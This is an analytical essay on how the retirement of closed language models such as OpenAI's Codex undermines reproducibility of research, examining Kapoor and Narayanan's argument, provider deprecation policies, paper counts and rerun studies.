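# Closed Model Deprecation and Irreproducible Research: The Kapoor–Narayanan Argument

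## The March 2023 post and its argument

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing language model, that it would shut the model down that Thursday. Academic researchers had already built a good deal of work on Codex, but they could not keep a copy because OpenAI had never published the model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, responded with *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that the shutdown would make the research on Codex impossible to reproduce, and that open models could help prevent this from happening again. The post was out by that Thursday, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) linked to it in a note with the same title.

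OpenAI's public list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 20 March as the notice date and 23 March as the shutdown date for four Codex models, including code-davinci-002, the version that matters most for the research. Users pasted the notice into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI said it was retiring the models because its newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding, and it told everyone to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo. One developer in the thread replied that switching took more than changing a model name, because he had spent his effort finding out what worked with Codex and the same prompts did not work on ChatGPT.

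### What Codex was

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described the first Codex models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They further trained GPT models, which predict text, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. To measure the result, they wrote HumanEval, 164 small programming problems with tests that a correct solution must pass. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model of the time, solved none.

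OpenAI (2021) opened an improved version to outside developers that August, as a private beta that was free at first. (The company has since reused the name for a coding agent that it launched in 2025. Here Codex always means the older models.)

Researchers soon found that Codex was good at tasks other than coding. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used it to break everyday goals, such as serving pies on a plate, into steps and put them in order. They wrote a few worked examples as Python classes, with a line of code for each step and each link between steps, and had Codex complete the class for a new goal. A short program then turned the code back into a diagram. When Codex was given the steps and had to work out the links, it scored 56.2 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while text-davinci-002, OpenAI's comparable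 model for ordinary text, scored 48.9. *The Magic of IF* (2023) contains a similar result for counterfactual reasoning, where a model must adapt a story's ending to a changed premise. Codex scored 74.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and text-davinci-002 scored 53.5.

A lot of general research on language models used code-davinci-002, despite the "code" in its name. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that people were using it "for all sorts of other purposes" (Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*). The Twitter user jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods when the news came, claimed that every paper in that field over the previous year or so had used the model. That is surely an overstatement, but it shows how the shutdown looked to someone in the middle of the work. The price also attracted users. The first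 reason one forum user gave for still using Codex was that it was free.

### Some terms

Codex was a *closed model*. Its owner did not publish its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so outsiders could use it only through an *API*, an interface that lets a program send a request to a model on a company's servers and get text back. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement *Language-Models-as-a-Service* in their paper of that name. An *open-weight model* is one that anybody with the hardware can download, store and run. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say this requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into units), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model.

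Companies often serve several versions of a closed model. A *snapshot* is a dated version, such as gpt-4-0613, that the company says it will not change while the version is available. An *alias* is an undated name, such as gpt-4, that the company can switch from one snapshot to another. *Deprecation* is the announcement that the company will retire a model, and *shutdown* is the date from which, as OpenAI now defines it, the model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". For Codex, the shutdown date was three days after the announcement.

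The last pair of terms, reproduction and replication, matters most for the argument. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same question with its own data. In language model research, a *reproduction* repeats a study with the same materials and model, while a *replication* tests the same claim with new materials or a different model.

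### The argument

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a short blog post, not a formal proof, but their reasoning breaks down into steps easily enough:

1. To verify a published result, an independent researcher needs the exact model that produced it.
2. A similar model will not do, because small changes in a model can have large effects downstream.
3. Only its owner can supply a closed model.
4. OpenAI, the owner of Codex, withdrew it.
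5. So nobody outside OpenAI can verify the results that researchers got from Codex, or build on them.

After complaints, OpenAI had promised to keep Codex available to researchers who applied, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought the promise was too vague to rely on.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued more broadly that language models had become infrastructure for other people's research and products, and that OpenAI was not maintaining it responsibly. Software companies usually give months or even years of notice before they retire a product. OpenAI itself had done so not long before. Its deprecation list shows that it announced the end of several older API services in June 2022 and closed them that December. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the problem to continue after Codex because OpenAI was then promising to keep snapshots of its newer models for only three months, which left the prospects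 for reproducible research on those models "dim-to-nonexistent".

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed open models as the remedy and named BLOOM. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) describes BLOOM as a team science project of unprecedented size, whose members trained a model on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages and then released it. Kapoor and Narayanan called it open source, but "open-weight" is a safer term because, as La Malfa and colleagues explain, its licence lets people copy and share the model but forbids certain uses. A researcher who starts a study on BLOOM can keep the model for good, but this doesn't help papers already written with Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan also hedged their proposal, writing that whether to open-source language models is "a complex question" with many other factors to consider.

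The core argument is weakest in its use of the word "reproducibility". Kapoor and Narayanan defined it as the ability to verify research findings independently, which is much wider than the National Academies' definition. Step 1 is close to true by definition in the narrower sense, because a different model means different conditions, but it is too strong in the wider sense, because a finding can be checked without rerunning the study. The post moves from the claim that nobody can run the study again to the claim that nobody can assess whether it was right, and the second claim needs its own argument.

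### Why a rerun on a newer model settles so little

The best part of the post is a one-sentence argument that if a researcher fails to reproduce a paper's results with a newer model, "there's no way to know" whether the models differ or the paper was flawed.

Suppose a paper reports a score R for Codex on some test, and somebody carefully reruns the study on a newer model and gets R′. Let μ_old and μ_new be the average scores that a correct version of the study would get from each model over many runs. Let e be whatever the original authors' mistakes added to their score, and let ε and ε′ be the luck of the two particular runs. Then

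R − R′ = (μ_old − μ_new) + e + (ε − ε′)

The gap between the reported score and the rerun score is the effect of changing the model, plus the error in the original study, plus sampling noise. Suppose the paper reports 60, the rerun gives 50, and noise is negligible. Several explanations fit these results equally well. Codex may have been ten points better at this task, and the paper may contain no error. The two models may be equally good, and a bug may have inflated the score by ten points. Or Codex may have been five points worse, and a bug may have added fifteen.

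Noise is the one term that a researcher can estimate. Codex picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Whether a single run solves the second problem is mostly luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions: a different but equally reasonable set of 164 problems would have given a different score. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Repeated runs on the same questions measure only prediction noise. That is enough to check whether a particular score on a particular test was right, but not to support a claim about how well a model writes code in general.

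The noise can be large. Wang works through the example of HumanEval for a model that gets half the problems right. If one compares only the overall scores of two models, they must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. After a shutdown, though, the question-by-question comparison is possible only if the original researchers kept the old model's result on each question, and averaging also requires several saved answers to each.

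Better statistics can measure the gap between the original result and the newer model's result more precisely, but they can't separate the part caused by the change of model from the part caused by error in the original result. Doing so requires rerunning the study on Codex. That removes the difference between models, so any gap that remains after enough repeats is the original error.

Even a rerun on the exact model can reveal only the mistakes it does not repeat. If the original team's scoring program has a bug and a second team uses the same program, both get the same wrong number. This is why the National Academies warn that exact reproducibility does not guarantee correctness.

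Second, "no way to know" is a little too strong. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) began with experiments on Codex, lost access to it, and later compared two snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo at writing tests that trigger known bugs. The March snapshot reproduced 164 bugs and the June snapshot only 72. This is a clear example of step 2, and anyone who saw only the second number might well have suspected the first. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the June snapshot was writing whole test files where their software expected single test methods, so the software could not process the answers. The cause was visible in the outputs, whereas a newer model that simply reasons a bit worse or better leaves nothing so obvious to find.

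### A hundred papers or hundreds?

Kapoor and Narayanan give two figures for the number of papers affected. Near the top of the post, they write that Codex "has been used in about a hundred academic papers". A few sentences later, they write that "hundreds" of papers would no longer be reproducible. They support only the first figure with a count. In a footnote, they explain that they searched computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, for abstracts from after August 2021 that contain the word "Codex", and found 96.

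Kapoor and Narayanan thought this count was likely too low, since it leaves out drafts and papers in other venues. It also misses papers that used Codex without naming it in the abstract. But the count can also overstate the harm, because an abstract may mention Codex only for comparison, and a paper that ran one of its ten experiments on Codex doesn't become worthless when Codex becomes unavailable.

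A few months later, Liesenfeld and colleagues put the figure at "at least 100" papers and mentioned a search with more than 150 hits among arXiv preprints and more than 800 on Google Scholar. They searched for "openai-davinci-002", which is not the name of any Codex model and could also match papers on text-davinci-002. "Hundreds" may well be true, but neither search establishes it. The solid figure is 96 abstracts that mention the model, and nobody had yet checked how many of those papers had results that depended on it.

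### What people can still check

After a model is shut down, anyone can still check a paper's code for mistakes if the authors released it, and reanalyse the model's outputs if the authors saved them. The National Academies already recommend sharing output data for steps that nobody can repeat exactly. Madaan and colleagues, who used Codex, were unsure in 2022 whether free access would last, so they released their code and the model's outputs.

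The third is replication on another model. "Codex scores 56.2 on this task" is a claim about Codex, so no other model can test it. "Models trained on code are better at this kind of reasoning than models trained on text" is a general claim, and other code models are a fair test of it, arguably a better one than Codex again. If the effect shows up in a second model, the general claim gains support even if nobody can still run the first, but a failure to find it brings back the ambiguity in the equation above. The post's reasoning is about failed attempts, but its conclusion, that outsiders could not assess the papers' validity at all, covers successful ones too. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar leap when they write that research on retired models can "no longer be replicated"; in the National Academies' terms, it can no longer be reproduced.

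Once a model is withdrawn, researchers can no longer do any check that needs a new answer from it, such as rerunning the original study, asking Codex a question its first users didn't think of, or testing whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result.

Researchers can use saved records to check some results after a model is withdrawn, but other checks require running the model again. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight models repeatedly turn prompts into lists of rules and conditions, and ranked them by how consistently they produced the same list. Within ten weeks, the company hosting the models had withdrawn four of them. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and his run logs, so he could audit seven of his own claims and assumptions without any new model outputs. Only one remained strongly supported. The top-ranked model, for example,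 kept its place in just 68% of statistical resamplings. Sarkar had also tried another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which returned nothing usable in 27 logged attempts. He later suspected that his own software had stopped waiting too soon, but he could not find out because the host had by then retired that model too.

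## OpenAI's response and how long its models lasted

OpenAI partly backed down within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company hadn't realised how much people liked Codex and that "we will continue to support it for researchers!", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI spokesperson, said access would be through the Researcher Access Program, which let researchers apply to use OpenAI's models.

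Kilpatrick also defended the original decision. He told critics that Codex had been "free and in a limited beta, with heavy rate limits", and that they shouldn't confuse it with the models OpenAI offered widely. That is a reasonable point about what OpenAI owed its users, since a beta label warns people that a product may change or disappear. But it is irrelevant to reproducibility, because a paper's results are just as hard to check whether the model was free or paid.

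Kapoor and Narayanan had already seen OpenAI's offer of access for researchers when they wrote their post, and they criticized it. Researchers had to fill out a form, and OpenAI decided who got access. The company hadn't explained who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many it would approve. It also offered access only "for a limited period of time" and gave no end date. This last objection seems the most serious, because people usually try to reproduce a paper after it comes out, sometimes years after. Another problem is that the application process lets OpenAI choose who can check research on its models.

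### When Codex really ended

OpenAI kept code-davinci-002 running after its listed shutdown date. A notice on OpenAI's status page, *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), reported a fifteen-minute partial outage on 2 June 2023, ten weeks after that date, so the model was still in service. On 6 July, OpenAI announced that it would retire a large group of older models, including code-davinci-002, on 4 January 2024. This is why the model appears twice in OpenAI's list of retired models, with shutdown dates more than nine months apart.

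In the comments under the post, a reader pointed out that Microsoft still offered Codex through Azure, its cloud service, and asked whether that would do for researchers. Azure would have given some researchers access for longer than OpenAI's own programme. Microsoft closed the model to new customers on 6 July 2023, but those who had already set up a deployment (their own running copy of the service) could keep using it. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gives 5 July 2024 as the planned end, but its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* records that Microsoft retired the model three weeks earlier, on 14 June 2024.

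The last listed date for code-davinci-002 is almost fifteen months later than the one Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about. Their claim that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the Codex papers was premature in March 2023, at least for researchers whom OpenAI approved or who had Azure deployments, but it was correct by the summer of 2024.

### A study under way at the time

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues were using Codex when the news came. Their paper, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), studied whether students who had passed one introductory programming course could get a model to write code for them. They recruited 120 students at three US institutions between March and July 2023. Each student saw examples of what a small program should do, such as turning the list 2, 2, 2 and the number 3 into 8, 8, 8, and described the program in plain English. Codex turned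 the description into code, the software tested it, and the student could revise the description and try again. The average student eventually solved 57% of the problems.

While this was under way, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex within a week. The researchers wrote that the shutdown would have seriously compromised their results, but a later delay let them use code-davinci-002 throughout.

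Students who took part in the last month did significantly better than earlier ones. The researchers suggested that students were getting used to ChatGPT or had taken their programming course more recently. If a forced switch had also given the later students a different model, that would have been a third possible explanation, with no good way to separate it from the other two.

The study was also partly protected against the loss of Codex because Nguyen and colleagues had based most of their analysis on runs of StarCoder, an open-weight code model that was nearly as good. They did this because of cost. Codex's answers vary from run to run, so measuring the quality of a description properly means running it through the model many times, usually 200, and this was too expensive for more than 2,000 descriptions. Because StarCoder's weights are open and the study's data are published, anyone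 can still rerun much of the analysis, although nobody can test new students with Codex.

They advised other researchers to avoid proprietary models. They admitted that this might reduce performance and that open models require expensive hardware. But the loss in performance was already small for this kind of work. They cite HumanEval scores of 46% for code-davinci-002 and 48% for the open-weight CodeLlama.

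### Did snapshots last only three months?

Kapoor and Narayanan based their pessimistic forecast for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a three-month limit that OpenAI soon dropped. On 13 June 2023, one day before the first GPT-4 snapshot turned three months old, OpenAI said it would keep the original versions until June 2024 at the earliest. The shutdown dates in the table come from OpenAI's list.

| Model | Release | Listed shutdown | Lifetime |
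|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 18 months |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-4.5-preview | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | under 5 months |

The forecast was far too short for the main models. Only gpt-4.5-preview, which OpenAI had labelled as a preview, had a lifespan anywhere near it. The forecast was still right that researchers would eventually lose access, since OpenAI set a shutdown date for all four models.

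The lifetimes in the table also somewhat overstate how long the models were open to new users. From 10 January 2024, only existing users could keep using gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. An independent researcher who read a paper on gpt-4-0314 that spring but had never used the snapshot could not rerun the study, even though existing users had access for another two years. The snapshot was open to new users for ten of its thirty-six months. This shorter period arguably matters more, because people who try to reproduce a study are more often than not new to the model.

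OpenAI's more recent flagship models are being retired sooner after release. The first GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, lasted 29 months. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, said in 2025 that the company wanted to give developers stability and "not force them to swap models every few months" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sixteen months is longer than that, but a research project that takes a year to run and another year to get through peer review would still outlast the model.

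Some researchers pay OpenAI to fine-tune a model, which means training a customised version on their own data. When OpenAI shuts down the original model, those versions generally become unavailable too.

### Listed dates are not always the real ones

OpenAI also listed a wrong shutdown date for at least one model besides Codex. Its list contains two dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October 2026. When OpenAI emailed developers about the October date, a user replied in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on the company's developer forum, that the model had already become unavailable in March. The user also noted that another model, codex-mini-latest, was still working four days after the shutdown date they had for it. OpenAI's list now has a later date for that model.

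The oddest case is a text-to-speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI listed it as shut down on 23 July. By November, OpenAI was listing it as deprecated but usable until January 2027.

Companies that host OpenAI's models also set their own retirement dates. In mid-2024, Microsoft planned to retire gpt-4-0314 on Azure in June 2025, nine months before OpenAI eventually retired it. Microsoft also repeatedly changed its dates for GPT-3.5. A dated log of a successful request is therefore better evidence that a model was available on a particular day than the published list, which may be off by months.

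For a researcher, an answer from the wrong model is worse than an error message. In late 2023 Microsoft changed the default version of GPT-4 on Azure from the March snapshot to the June one, and it upgraded customers who had left automatic updates on. Their programs kept working, but on a different model. Google may be doing something similar now. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party digest, describes a Google notice of 1 December 2026 that combines upcoming deprecations with "automatic routing" for Gemini 2.5 models. If that means Google will send requests for an old model to a newer one, a researcher who reran a study carelessly could get a full set of results without using the model in the paper.

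### Notice periods in late 2026

OpenAI now has a written policy of giving at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for coding. It may withdraw previews with much less notice, "such as 2 weeks", and it can retire any model sooner if safety or compliance requires it. Codex was a beta, so the nearest category today would be a preview. Even two weeks' notice would have been much better than the three days given for Codex.

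OpenAI has mostly followed these rules. It announced the retirement of GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 exactly six months ahead. When it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it promised advance notice before any retirement from the API, and it later gave six months' notice.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the exception. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down their remaining main snapshots on 14 January 2027. These snapshots are not previews and don't look like specialised variants. OpenAI gives no reason alongside the dates and doesn't invoke the safety exception. On 30 October a user complained in the title of an OpenAI Developer Forum thread that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the thread had no replies by mid-November.

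The closest thing to an explanation is nine months older. In January, OpenAI (2026) said that it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. But that announcement was about ChatGPT, and it said that nothing was changing in the API for the time being. Low demand may well be the reason for the API shutdown too. It is not one of the exceptions in the policy, though. (GPT-4o is also the model that OpenAI's list now recommends as a replacement for Codex.)

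Anthropic promises less notice for its Claude models. Its *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and recent notice periods have been close to that minimum. Claude Opus 3 got about six months in 2025, but Claude Opus 4 got 62 days in 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60. Anthropic also publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. This may be more useful than a long notice period to someone planning a study, because the date is available when the study starts.

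Google Cloud also publishes release and retirement dates for its current stable Gemini models, and requests for a retired model typically return an error. These dates can also change. In April 2026, Google Cloud reported in its *Vertex AI release notes* that it had changed the retirement date of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October.

Providers sometimes remove settings from models that are still available. Many studies set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and a faithful rerun needs the same setting. In the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related ones, so a program that still sends them gets an error. Researchers who want to repeat an older study of an available Claude model at its original temperature now have to use an older API version.

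### Notice, preservation and access

A longer notice period helps people whose studies are still running, because they can finish collecting data, repeat the important runs and save the outputs. It doesn't help a reader who doubts their paper two years later. In October 2026, someone asked on the OpenAI Developer Forum for archived outputs and logs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI had shut down in September 2024 after ten months' notice, a long period by current standards.

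Preservation means that a company keeps a model's weights after it stops serving the model. Anthropic publicly committed to this on 4 November 2025 (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make past models available again. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no such promise. Deleting the weights would make it impossible to restore access to a model, but preserving them doesn't by itself let outsiders rerun a study. Anthropic acknowledges the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" as a downside of retirement, and it hopes to reopen past models "at some point".

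Once a model is shut down, researchers can rerun an experiment only through research access, which is patchy. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. That might suit a business that needs to keep a product running, but it seems a poor fit for a graduate student who wants to repeat one experiment.

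Anthropic has gone further with a single model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app, and to API users who request access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to grant these requests liberally. Anyone Anthropic approves can therefore still rerun a study of Opus 3. But researchers have to apply and Anthropic decides who gets access, which is the arrangement Kapoor and Narayanan objected to in 2023. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for its other models, because the cost of keeping them all available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

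## Studies that counted or reran affected papers

Shutdown dates show when researchers lost access to a model, but not how many papers depended on it or whether those papers were right. To investigate these questions, some researchers counted the papers that used retired models, some tried to rerun published studies, and others gave two versions of a model the same test to see how much the answers changed.

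### Counting the papers

The largest count covers biomedical research. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to search 61,077 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for those that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They then looked up when each model's owner had retired it or planned to. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found them 96% accurate on average. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues found 5,242 papers, compared with the 96 that Kapoor and Narayanan found using much the same method when they searched abstracts for "Codex".

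Those papers contain 8,931 mentions of the 50 most popular models, where a paper that used two models counts twice. Commercial closed models make up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest are consumer products with no published versions. In 41.6% of all mentions, the model was shut down no later than two years after the paper came out. This includes the 2.9% of mentions where the model was already gone at publication.

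The 2.9% is low partly because the field is young. Half of the mentions date from 2025, and most of the models in the sample were still running. Among mentions of models that had shut down by the time of the count, 28.5% appeared after the shutdown. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after that.

All of this measures lost access. Shutting down Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't change whether a paper about it was correct, and counting abstracts can't show whether it was.

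The 41.6% is also probably too low because of how Wolfrath and colleagues matched model names to shutdown dates. They excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", but they kept "GPT-4" and "GPT-3.5-turbo" and gave both a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. These names are aliases, and OpenAI shut down some of the snapshots behind them much earlier. For example, a September 2023 paper that used gpt-3.5-turbo must have used the March or June snapshot from that year, and OpenAI lists both as shut down in September 2024. The paper's model was available for only one more year, but it is counted as available for three, so the paper is left out of the 41.6%. The two names account for 42% of all mentions, so the undercount could be large.

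GPT-4o, which accounted for another 15% of mentions, had no shutdown date when the team checked in July 2026. OpenAI has since announced one for January 2027. If every GPT-4o paper fell within the two-year window, the total would rise to 56%, but the true figure is lower because some of those papers came out before January 2025. Relying on listed dates can also make the count too high, because models sometimes stay available past them. In April 2025, a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum asked why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was still available seven months after its listed shutdown date.

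### Rerunning the studies

For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published studies that used language models. They started with 85 papers, 78 from ICSE 2024 and seven from ASE 2024, two leading software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to include everything needed for a rerun, and only five of those 18 ran.

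The five studies were by Pan, Ahmed, Siddiq, Zhou and Xiao, each with colleagues. The team ran each study up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They used the results to estimate a range that should contain 95% of runs, and treated an original result as reproducible if it fell inside that range.

| Original study | Task | Reported results inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Translating code into other languages | Neither of 2 averages |
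| Ahmed and colleagues | Summarising code | None |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | About two thirds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parsing system logs | 25 of 32 |

None of the five studies could be reproduced in full. Angermeir and colleagues rated the last two as partly reproducible and the other three as not reproducible. The rating for Zhou's study offers limited reassurance because some of its measures vary widely from run to run. One precision score ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, a range that includes the reported 75% but also almost any other plausible value.

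The gap between reported and rerun results is largest for Pan's study. The original paper reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python worked, while the range from fifteen reruns was 45.6% to 55.3%. For translations from Go, the paper reported 85.5% and the range was 50.1% to 54.5%. Chance can't explain the gap, since no rerun averaged above 56%. But the paper didn't say which snapshot of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. They also had to rebuild the software environment that runs the translated programs. The original study may have used a snapshot that was better at this task, it may contain a mistake, or the rebuilt environment may have caused some translations to fail.

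A shutdown was not to blame in this case. If the original study used a different snapshot, the obvious candidate is gpt-4-0314, the only GPT-4 snapshot before gpt-4-0613. Existing users could still run it for months after the rerun's results came out, and one of them could perhaps have settled the matter, but that is no longer possible.

Ahmed's study is much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan feared. It tested whether a model summarises code better when the prompt also contains automatically extracted information about that code. Nobody could rerun the experiments that used code-davinci-002, which were most of the study and included those that measured how much each kind of information helped. Only a smaller comparison on gpt-3.5-turbo remained, again with no snapshot named. On a newer snapshot, the typical score rose from 17.0 to 19.2 for Java but fell from 16.4 to 15.0 for Python and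 from 20.0 to 16.8 for PHP.

The rerun also weakened the paper's conclusion. The extra information still helped slightly with Java, but the simpler prompt now did better with Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer snapshot needs different prompts. That is plausible, but the natural way to check would be to rerun the experiments that tested the method's parts one at a time, and those need Codex.

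### Missing code and missing models

Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 were too incomplete for the team to repair. These 50 would not have run even with an open-weight model, so withdrawn models were not the main reason that so few studies ran.

Angermeir and colleagues list a withdrawn model as an obstacle for five of the 18 papers that had looked complete. Missing files affected six, as did unspecified versions of other software. Two of the five papers with a withdrawn model still ran in part, and the other three each had at least one other listed problem, such as broken code or a discontinued outside service. So none of the 18 papers clearly failed to run only because of a model shutdown.

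This is a serious problem for any account that blames irreproducible research mainly on closed models. But the figures also understate the effect of shutdowns. For the 50 papers without usable code, the model's availability hardly mattered because there was nothing to run on it. The team also did its work while OpenAI still offered GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both have since been shut down, according to the dates in Wolfrath and colleagues, so at least four of the five reruns can no longer be repeated. An author who forgot to upload a script can still do so, but can't restore a model that has been shut down.

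In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) tracked these problems over time. (Siddiq also led the regular-expression study in the table.) They read 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and inspected the accompanying code and data. Only 13.3% of the papers had none of the problems they looked for. The share with missing or unusable code fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Versioning problems, such as a model name with no version, rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Problems with access or licences rose from 29% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, then fell to 40%.

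Siddiq and colleagues attribute the two increases to proprietary models. They may well be right, but their categories cover much more than proprietary models. A paper has a versioning problem if it doesn't specify the version of a Python package, and an access problem if its code has no clear licence.

The mix of papers also changed. The earlier papers come from journals, many conferences and preprint servers, while those added from 2024 on come from just three top conferences. These conferences have committees that check authors' code, which could explain some of the drop in missing code. The change in mix explains the rise in versioning problems less easily, since stricter conferences would be expected to have fewer of them.

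### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A rerun on a different model mixes the effect of changing the model with any errors in the original study. Researchers can measure the effect of the model change alone by running the same test on two versions while both are available. In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

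Their first version, from July 2023, drew a lot of attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the most striking result, that GPT-4 had recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and this seemed to prove it.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. The March version listed all the numbers it needed to divide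 by, then gave an answer without dividing.

They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from a long, expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat. Companies then adjust its behaviour often, through cheaper fine-tuning. On this view, the test showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

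Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers to the test in a revised version that October. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but by much less than before. The March snapshot now got about 70% of the composites right, which hardly fits with always answering "prime".

The choice of numbers probably explains this. Kapoor and Narayanan had excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model could get close to 70% by checking only the last digit.

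The revised results also support the point about behaviour. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March snapshot did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June snapshot mostly replied "[No]". Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%. So most of the drop came from the June snapshot not following an instruction that had helped the March snapshot a lot.

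When someone reruns an old study with its original prompts, the score changes whether the model has lost the capability or just needs a different prompt to show it. The distinction affects what they can try next, because a new prompt can't restore a lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in slides from that October that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

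The dispute was possible only because both snapshots were still running. Kapoor and Narayanan found the flaw by asking the March model a question that was not in the original study.

### Newer measurements

In *Chasing Shadows* (February 2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hate speech. The original paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so they tested three models from the GPT-4 family. The system caught 82% of the hateful posts with gpt-4-0613, 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview and 62% with GPT-4.1. The outputs suggest that the two later models applied a narrower definition of hate speech. GPT-4.1, for example, classed a crude insult to an unvaccinated person as toxic but not as hate. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 security papers and found that 53 did not identify their model precisely. None of the 53 discussed the problem.

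A user can switch between two of these models without noticing. When OpenAI withdrew gpt-4-0125-preview in March 2026, the automation platform Make told its customers that it would send their requests to GPT-4.1. Make added in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that existing workflows might still display the old name. On the hate speech test, that switch would raise the detection rate from 41% to 62%.

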